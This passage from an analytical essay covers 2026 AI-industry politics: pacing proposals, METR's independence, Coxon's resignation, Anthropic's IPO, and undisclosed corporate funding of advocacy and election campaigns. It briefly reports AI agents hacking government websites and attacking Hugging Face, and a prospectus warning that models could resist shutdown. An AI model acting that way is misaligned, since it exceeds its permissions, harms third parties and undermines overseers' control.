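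Amodei proposed three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training. He thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense at the time because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

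His affiliation was obvious, and he acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This may be true, and it may be the only kind of slowdown that competing companies would accept, but it means he was not offering to give up Anthropic's lead.

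Altman agreed within a day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because AI systems help build their successors inside the companies, before any release.

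| | Employees' letter, 28 July | Coxon, 8 September | Amodei, 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Government help to build tools for a later slowdown | A pause | Embedded evaluators now, coordinated limits later |
| Visible affiliation | Current staff, nearly a quarter of them anonymous | Former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher | Head of Anthropic |
| Possible gain | No loss of ground if all companies slow together | Attention, perhaps a role in advocacy | A protected lead and a reputation for caution before a share sale |
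| Possible loss | Slower growth, but little risk at work | His job and unvested shares | Slower growth and conflict with the White House |

Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, was suspicious that the heads of three rival companies had agreed on a remedy within days of a frightening post going viral. He declined to call it staged, but he thought that rivals agree so quickly only when the deal suits all of them. The July letter is a simpler explanation for the speed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the idea of pacing six weeks earlier, and Altman had already discussed it with White House officials. The deal may still have suited them all, as Kinzinger suspected, but this history makes Coxon's post look less like a necessary part of a plan.

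### A cartel, or a speed limit

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. An agreement on how fast to improve AI models could fall under the same prohibition, so Amodei wanted the government to mediate the discussions or at least enable them. David Sacks replied on X, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," according to a Townhall column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley also argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

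How the limit would affect the leading companies' head start depends on whom it binds. Erickson put the gap between the best closed models and the open ones at about four months. If a rule halved the speed of the leading companies only, the followers would gain half a month of progress every month and catch up after eight months. If it halved everyone's speed, the followers would take eight months instead of four to reach the leaders' present position, so the head start would double.

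In Amodei's summary, the limits would apply to frontier AI companies, which would seem to let followers catch up. But a follower that reached the frontier would presumably come under the limits too, so it could join the leaders but not easily overtake them. A company in first place might reasonably prefer that to an open race, even if it lost some of its lead.

Gavin Baker, a prominent technology investor, thought that Amodei was surely sincere, but also that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term" (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). Baker objected because he did not want a few people to control intelligence. If he is right, evidence of Amodei's sincerity does not answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a sincere proposal can still concentrate power.

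In the Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the biggest AI companies were building a "moat" and using safety as the reason. He meant mainly that they could present themselves to investors, chipmakers and cloud companies as the safest bet, and so win the money and computing power that smaller competitors also need. A company could profit this way without any new law.

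Erickson's column makes a better argument than its talk of a conspiracy when it contrasts audits, whose largely fixed cost favours large companies, with legal liability, which grows with the harm a product causes. He complained that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability. A developer that wanted to show its proposals were not self-serving could support both audits and liability. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, similarly compared public statements with lobbying. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. OpenAI did support the Illinois audit law, so its record is mixed. But a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily while opposing a law that would require them can still send them away.

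President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax". Other critics accepted the danger but thought the companies were asking for too little. Sarah Shoker, who repeated the distraction charge that month, said the conversation was more comfortable for Silicon Valley than one about data centres, surveillance or war. Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the companies were redirecting political will. His complaint has some support, because four days after Coxon called for a pause, Amodei published a proposal that explicitly ruled out a halt. However, the July letter shows that the companies already preferred pacing before Coxon's post, so Amodei did not devise the idea to blunt the demand for a pause.

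### The dispute over METR

Amodei named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an example of the evaluators he meant. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help and whether they could become dangerous. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which a former OpenAI researcher founded, and became independent in 2023. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Sacks said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

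METR says it takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). The companies do give it access to their models and large amounts of free use for testing. In August, METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, as well as organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

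Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack author, claimed on 14 September that METR was nonetheless "on Anthropic's payroll". Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, placed Anthropic shares in a charitable foundation. Bass says this foundation is by far the main funder of a network of groups that includes METR and an organisation supporting journalism about AI. He argues that as Anthropic's value rises, the foundation can give more and the groups can warn more loudly, which increases demand for regulation and attention to Anthropic's models. He concluded that all of these groups need Anthropic to stay in business.

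The size of the shareholding is plausible but uncertain. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate of up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, worth as much as $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Protos did not check Bass's wider claims, but it found that the latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the foundation he named, lists $10.1 billion in assets, groups private investments into broad categories and does not mention Anthropic. The filing therefore neither confirms nor refutes his claim that Anthropic shares make up most of the portfolio.

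Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". This answers an accusation of greed but not the main point, because a foundation's budget can depend on a share price even if its donor gains nothing. Bass's account also named Coefficient Giving as a funder. Alexander Berger, who runs it, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

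The claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false if METR follows its own rule. The weaker claim, that METR would suffer if Anthropic's shares collapsed, depends on how much of the $71 million came from donors who rely on those shares. A breakdown of METR's income by donor would largely settle that question.

METR's social ties and lack of authority may matter more than its donors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks,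 but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Anthropic's later arrangement with METR gives Gyges some support. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. It kept the right to require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A right like this is reasonable, since a report could reveal how to attack the company's systems, but it would be more reassuring if someone other than Anthropic decided what counted as sensitive.

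Evaluators sometimes publish damaging findings about companies they have worked with. In September Transluce, which had tested systems for OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. METR also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack involved OpenAI's agents, so the investigation is little evidence of how METR would treat Anthropic. Conrad Stosz of Transluce thought it was still "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means", and asked whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Olson reported that some people with ties to Washington were considering starting their own evaluation organisations, so METR's critics may include future competitors.

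### Why resigning did not clear Coxon

Bass ended his account of the network by presenting Coxon as an example of its self-reinforcing messages. Erickson wrote that Coxon had spent no more than four months at Anthropic, and that the Wall Street Journal had published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon posted. He said Coxon had received a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, and that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor. Erickson also cited the researcher Parker Thayer, who found that 76 percent of a sample of 3,500 accounts that had reposted Coxon were foreign.

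Erickson disclosed that Claude wrote nearly all of the column and that he made only a few edits, which is a reason to check every link in it. The column gets at least one detail wrong, describing Moskovitz as the leader of Anthropic's first large funding round. The company's May 2021 announcement named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as one of several participants. The claims about the scholarship and the three groups remain allegations until someone confirms them in the donors' grant records.

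Even if those claims are true, they are weaker evidence of a campaign than they seem. People who run AI safety groups are the most likely to notice and share a post like Coxon's, and a major funder in a small field has probably supported many of them. If the fund had supported 70 percent of such groups, a figure invented for illustration, there would be about a one-in-three chance that three groups chosen at random had all received its money. It also seems unlikely that a scholarship given in 2022 was meant to pay for an attack on Anthropic four years later.

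If Thayer drew the 3,500 accounts at random, the sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points, so the share of foreign accounts really was high. But most X users live outside the United States, and a post with more than 150 million views would reach many of them. To show that the foreign activity was unusual, Thayer would need to compare the post with other viral English-language posts on a similar subject.

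There is better evidence that Coxon planned his announcement with help. Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation, and the newspaper exclusive also suggests preparation. Neither fact suggests that Anthropic was involved. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and people who intend to accuse a powerful employer have good reason to seek advice first.

People who leave a company give up their salary, but critics had started to define affiliation by friends, funders and shared beliefs, which people don't lose by resigning. By that definition, almost nobody who knows the technology well and fears it could count as independent. Coxon's message also sounded much like what his former employer was saying. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but a critic who believes that fear sells AI can say that it advertised Anthropic whatever he intended.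 The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI did treat his post as an opportunity to highlight their safety efforts.

A narrower suspicion, that Coxon was sincere but mistaken, is harder to dismiss, because giving up his shares only made it less likely that he was lying. In the earlier example, a reader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real should raise that to about 82 percent if the chance of a false warning is 0.05. That figure might suit deliberate lies by someone in Coxon's position. But if nearly everyone around him already believed in the danger, the chance that he would sincerely warn of it even if it were not real might be 0.3, and the reader should then rise only to about 43 percent. His resignation is good evidence of what he believes, but to learn whether he is right, we need evidence that does not depend on the same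 group of people, such as the records of the Hugging Face attack.

### The share offering as a motive

Anthropic submitted its confidential draft for a share sale on 1 June and called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June. The letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between then and 26 October, when the company published its prospectus. The motive therefore existed throughout, but it cannot explain everyone who agreed, because SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, had already sold its shares in June, and Google has been a public company for decades.

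It is also unclear whether calls for a slowdown raise an AI company's value. The possibility of a pause caused global markets to dip on 14 September. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could strain its finances and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A real slowdown could therefore hurt the company badly. A cynic would reply that this is why Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it is easy to call for a slowdown without acting on it.

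In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary technical matter and played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. The 93 pages of risks include many that any large company would list. This counts against the idea that Anthropic was selling shares by frightening people, since we would then expect the prospectus to emphasise the dangers of AI. But it suggests that the company chose a calmer tone for investors than Amodei used in his essay.

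In its prospectus, Anthropic still warned that its models could "resist shutdown", and that flaws in one model could pass to its successors and be hard to detect, CBS News reported. It also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Yet Mowshowitz interpreted the core of its business plan as having AI build better AI, and Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it failed. David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

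Anthropic also described AI regulation as uncertain and rapidly changing, and named disagreement over its stance on political and social questions as a risk to the business. It listed Amodei's reputation as another risk factor (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Warnings can also create legal trouble, because they are an obvious place to look for proof of what a company knew. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models that could cause catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

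Investors were not deterred. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 set earlier in November, and they opened at $111.50. But its revenue had grown from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, which is enough to explain the strong demand without Amodei's essay.

Going public also raised the question of whether shareholders could force the company to drop its caution. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary investors cannot outvote them. This protects any sincere commitment to safety from shareholders who want faster growth, but it also leaves outsiders relying heavily on the judgement of the people who made it.

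### From proposals to voluntary commitments

Within days of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for policing AI. California's governor signed two auditing laws on 9 September, the day after the post, but the post cannot have caused them because legislators had settled their contents in August.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The administration also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. These steps resemble parts of what Amodei had asked for, but neither limits how fast companies may develop AI.

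In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still offered an "early outline" of possible legislation. Amodei wanted it to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. This went further than a voluntary audit, and a legal speed limit would bind Anthropic along with its competitors. But he also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, so his proposal still fell short of what Coxon had asked for.

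On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" and would not bend to business or political pressure, the Hindustan Times reported. Mowshowitz had interpreted the prospectus to mean that, apart from the embedded evaluators, the company would pace the frontier only if the whole industry did. The two are consistent if Anthropic would delay a particular model it considered unsafe but would not otherwise let itself fall behind its rivals. The difference will matter when Anthropic has a model that it cannot show is safe using its own tests and a competitor is about to release a better one.

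## Campaigns that did not tell audiences which companies paid

Readers of Amodei's essay could see that he ran Anthropic and discount his argument accordingly. In 2026, campaigns on both sides of the argument over regulation made it much harder to see who funded them. OpenAI paid for one that asked for child-safety rules, and a political network funded by AI executives and investors paid for another that presented AI as a race with China.

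### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

The coalition came out of a California dispute over children's use of chatbots. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have tightly restricted children's access to them. He signed a milder one, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the vetoed bill, responded by proposing a ballot initiative, a law that Californians would vote on directly. In December OpenAI proposed a rival initiative that largely repeated the law Newsom had signed. Under the terms of both, whichever received more votes would win, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). Critics thought OpenAI was trying to block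 the stronger rules.

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required developers to estimate users' ages, undergo independent child-safety audits and stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children. Common Sense Media gave up proposed bans on phones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexual conversation. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that it also gave up a right for individuals to sue over violations, which left enforcement to the state's attorney general. OpenAI openly supported the measure. Common Sense Media (2026) named the company in the headline of the announcement, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters he hoped other states would copy the measure.

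The day before, three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political action committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million to promote the measure. On 1 April, an investigation by the San Francisco Standard revealed that the lawyers had formed the coalition. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) recounts the investigation in detail. Zukas writes for a company that sells privacy software, so he has his own interest in debates about age checks.

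In February, emails to child-safety groups described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in legally required small print on an attached flyer. In March the coalition's public relations firms wrote again, asking groups to endorse general principles such as checking users' ages and limiting advertising to children. These emails did not mention OpenAI, even in small print. The coalition introduced itself to the public on 17 March with 14 member organisations, and neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI.

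Two of the 14 members resigned when they learned who was paying. A third heard about OpenAI's role only when the Standard's reporter called. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats a remark by an anonymous non-profit leader, who described "a very grimy feeling" and called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading", though not outright lies. Josh Golin, who runs the children's group Fairplay, found out before joining and declined. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that he said he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children. The emails also named members of the state assembly as collaborators, but their offices told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

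Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, said the coalition's website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", which means making a company's campaign look like a spontaneous movement of citizens. The French article *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reports that coalition members and an OpenAI executive defended the campaign's aims in a joint statement to the Standard. They said they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety, but that goal does not explain why the emails left out the funder.

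Groups that received the March emails saw a new organisation and a list of principles, and had little reason to connect either with the January announcement. OpenAI could fairly point out that anyone who followed that announcement already knew it backed the measure. But even some news coverage got the relationship backwards. An NBC Bay Area story, summarised in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as though the company had come to help an existing group.

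### A disclosure that few people would find

OpenAI had told the state of California about its sponsorship, but it did not tell the groups. On 22 January, weeks before the emails, the company's Ann O'Leary signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form that California requires of some limited liability companies involved in political campaigns. She certified under penalty of perjury that it was true and complete. The committee's name on the form begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", but the website left out "sponsored by OpenAI".

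To find the filing, a charity worker deciding whether to answer an email would have had to know that such forms exist, search the state's records and recognise the committee under its longer name. Few people would do that before answering a request to support children's safety. Journalists and opponents do search these records, so the filing was still useful, but most of the groups could benefit only after someone else had found it.

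The more someone would have discounted a company's message, the more this omission could mislead them. Suppose they judged endorsements the way the reader in the earlier invented example judged warnings. If they didn't know that the sponsor had a strong reason to exaggerate, their estimate of the proposals' merit would be about 21 percentage points too high. Experiments can test whether real audiences adjust this much.

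Each of the fourteen member organisations decided for itself whether to endorse the principles, so their endorsements were to some extent separate judgements. Most had not resigned by the time the Standard published its article, and they could reasonably support age checks and limits on advertising regardless of who paid for the campaign. But OpenAI had chosen the principles, and an organisation that knew this might have asked what was missing from them.

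### What OpenAI stood to gain

Both Gizmodo and Zukas pointed to Sam Altman's other business, World, which he chairs. World sells a biometric identity product to websites that need to check ages, so a law requiring age checks could bring it customers. This is a conflict of interest, but probably not the main one. The California measure asked developers to estimate ages, and in January OpenAI had introduced its own system that guesses a user's age from account information and behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have complied without buying from World, although some other companies might have become World's customers.

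The company's interest in limiting its legal liability was more direct. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, reported that by March at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations they linked to ChatGPT. EPIC and other organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure completely, partly because they thought it would limit families' ability to sue. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, two other groups had already complained to legislators that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly to cover emotional distress caused by chatbots and would shield companies from liability over children's mental health.

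John Bennett, who led one of those groups, suggested another motive. If voters approved the measure, legislators would need a two-thirds majority to change it, which would make it hard to respond to unforeseen dangers. By this account, OpenAI was accepting moderate rules to prevent stricter ones. Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country. Both claims could be true if other states' laws were weak.

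These critics could examine the proposal closely because they knew OpenAI was behind it. Anyone can judge whether a definition of "severe harms" is too narrow, but a reader who knows that the sponsor is defending lawsuits over suicides will probably look at that definition first.

After the ballot campaign stalled, its backers turned to the legislature. On 31 August OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, another California bill on young people's use of AI, this time using its own name throughout. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) set out the company's position on its website. Seven months earlier, O'Leary had signed the form identifying OpenAI as the coalition's sponsor. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI also promoted the parental controls and study tools in its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. This was advertising too, but readers of the letter could see that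 it came from OpenAI.

### Paying influencers to talk about China

While OpenAI's coalition was asking for rules, another campaign used social media to build enthusiasm for American AI. In April 2026 the marketing agency SM4 offered lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 for each video about AI and China. Taylor Lorenz revealed the offer in WIRED, and the newsletter article *The Influence Machine* describes her findings. The instructions for the videos came from the non-profit Build American AI and included sample scripts about China stealing American jobs. One script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

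The agency was looking for creators with left-of-centre audiences who made what it called "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content. Viewers would have seen someone they followed for advice on family life giving what sounded like her own opinion, with no sign of who had paid for it. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied. These viewers might well have distrusted the same message from him, which may be why the campaign wanted creators they already liked.

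The influencers had no special knowledge of AI or China. Audiences trusted them because they seemed honest and seemed to have nothing to gain, so a hidden payment of $5,000 removes the reason for that trust.

The campaign also encouraged influencers to present China's progress as a risk to American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Many Americans already fear that AI will take their jobs or misuse their data. If they come to blame China, they have less reason to ask for rules on American companies. This is framing in Entman's sense because the campaign presents a foreign rival as the cause and faster American development as the remedy. Some of the claims about China may be accurate, just as some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos were, but viewers needed to know about the payment to judge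 how much to trust them.

Build American AI is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must report its donors. The network also includes Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Unlike the super PAC, Build American AI can run advertisements about political issues without disclosing its donors.

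The records name Brockman and his wife as donors, so their gifts are not evidence that OpenAI paid for the influencers or planned the campaign. An executive can hold political views that his company does not share. OpenAI endorsed audit laws in Illinois and California in 2026, while the network that Brockman, its president, helped to fund was campaigning for light federal regulation. But a company can also benefit when it supports a rule in public while one of its leaders pays to elect people who oppose such rules.

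### Anthropic's money and the other network

Supporters of stricter regulation built a similar network. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in 2025, after Leading the Future started. It works with separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that it had raised $80 million by summer 2026, half of it from Anthropic.

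Anthropic had publicly announced a $20 million donation in February, so people who followed AI politics knew it was involved. Other voters could still miss it, because names such as "Public First" and "Jobs and Democracy", one of the linked super PACs, do not show that an AI company is a major donor. The same is true of "Think Big". Public First Action is also a non-profit that does not have to name all its donors, and critics object to Build American AI having the same legal privilege.

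After the November elections, Carson celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although part of the AI industry had paid for his side. His statement is defensible, because most of the industry's other political money opposed new rules. But someone who heard only that statement would think the public had beaten the companies, when one frontier developer had helped defeat candidates favoured by the president of another.

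An affiliation is prominent if the audience learns about it along with the message. It is technically public if a determined person could find it in official records or old announcements, and hidden if it appears in no public document. The table labels each campaign's affiliations as they were when the audience encountered the campaign.

| Message | What the audience was told | The affiliation |
|---|---|---|
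| Announcement of the California measure, January | OpenAI's name in the headline | Prominent |
| Coalition's emails, February | Common Sense as sponsor, with OpenAI in a flyer's small print | Technically public |
| Coalition's website, March | Nothing about OpenAI | Technically public, through the state filing |
| Influencer videos about China | Nothing about the sponsor | Hidden until WIRED's report |
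| Public First Action's campaigns | A name that does not mention Anthropic | Technically public, through Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI's letter on SB 1119, August | OpenAI's name | Prominent |

Neither the coalition nor Public First Action told audiences which companies paid, but the coalition behaved worse. Anthropic publicly announced its gift to Public First Action, while OpenAI identified itself in a legally required filing. The coalition also asked other organisations to publicly support it without telling them whom they would be helping. A voter who does not know about Anthropic's donation may misjudge an advertisement, but a children's charity that unknowingly joined a coalition backed by OpenAI could lose the trust of the families it works with.

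### OpenAI's demands that its critics name their funders

OpenAI had itself insisted that its critics' funding mattered. In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for California's SB 53, and Tyler Johnston's Midas Project. OpenAI wanted to know, among other things, who funded them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode's support for Musk's side in court had raised questions about its funding. Encode and the Midas Project replied that Musk did not fund them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

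Kwon's question was reasonable because Musk owns a rival AI business. If he had been paying for attacks on OpenAI, readers would have wanted to know, just as they would want to know who paid for METR. The groups also had good reason to object, since a subpoena is expensive and frightening for a small charity, and OpenAI demanded private communications as well. OpenAI could have asked the question publicly and let readers draw their own conclusions if the groups refused to answer.

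A few months after it sent the subpoenas, OpenAI was the only funder of a coalition whose website did not mention the company. If Encode's funding was relevant to its arguments about OpenAI, the coalition's funding was at least as relevant to the groups it asked for endorsements. Encode's denial was also easier to check, since the coalition's members did not know to ask about its funding.

### What the money achieved in November

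Neither network got clear value for its money in the 2026 elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed (59 percent) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 it backed (85 percent) won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's higher rate does not show that its money worked better, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won anyway.

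The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in June, when Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. In South Carolina, committees connected to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

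Both networks concentrated on the primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. They spent $50.7 million on those contests, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections by late October, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future considered primaries a better way to make candidates known and to influence their views on AI. The Intercept instead thought that the networks had retreated once they saw how unpopular AI and its data centres had become.

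Winning candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulation that the network's funders opposed. Public First had better reason to expect agreement from Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a seat in Congress with the network's help. Wiener had been writing such bills before Public First existed, so the network probably backed him for views he already held. A critic could still add this to the capture charge, since Anthropic supported Wiener's law and then funded a network that supported him.

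Disclosure most clearly affected the donors. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but he withdrew the offer after the campaign against Bores, when many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. The employees could object because Brockman's earlier gift was on the public record. Few voters read such records, but a donor's colleagues may, and their opinion can matter more to him than a stranger's.

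### Company ties missing from a policy paper

Researchers can also leave out affiliations that readers would want to know about. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) found that a paper urging governments to base AI policy on evidence did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. They thought this mattered because a demand for strong evidence can become a reason to delay regulation, as it did when tobacco companies called for more research into whether smoking was harmful.

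The comparison with tobacco is limited because cigarette makers had evidence of harm and disputed it, while much of the evidence about future AI systems does not exist yet. A researcher with shares in a start-up may also want better evidence for the same reasons as a colleague without shares, and 12 of the paper's 17 authors were not found to have undisclosed ties. The undisclosed ties therefore don't show that companies shaped the paper's argument.

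A university job title can be incomplete, as Hinton's was on the 2023 extinction statement. An undisclosed post or shareholding is harder to notice than a research grant, because the work appears under the name of a university. Casper and colleagues must have found the five authors' ties somewhere, so the ties were technically public, but an official who read only the paper would have assumed that none of the 17 authors had a commercial interest.

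## Experiments on what audiences do when an interest is disclosed

To test whether disclosing an author's commercial interests makes readers trust a text less, researchers can give the same text to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them about those interests. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a warning about AI. Researchers have varied what the warnings say and sometimes who gives them, but not whether readers know that the author works for a developer or owns its shares. Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from medicine and science communication, so it applies to AI only indirectly.

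### The nearest tests with AI

The closest test is an experiment from China, described in Zhang (2026), *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* In it, 635 adults saw a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post was attributed to an AI system, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or prominent science commentators. Participants had to look at it for 40 seconds, then rated its credibility and their own fear of AI. Zhang released the raw data in June 2026 with a description that includes no results.

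Those data can show whether people believe a company's warning less than a scientist's, but not why, because companies and scientists differ in expertise and reputation as well as financial interest. Only about 106 people saw each source, so researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average). They could easily miss a smaller difference.

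American focus groups give some indication of how audiences receive warnings from company heads. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August at which liberals and conservatives reacted to a script about AI risk. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

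People may have responded better to an event they could judge for themselves than to an executive's word. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not report assigning people to the versions at random. The conservatives' reaction may also have had more to do with politics than with anyone owning shares.

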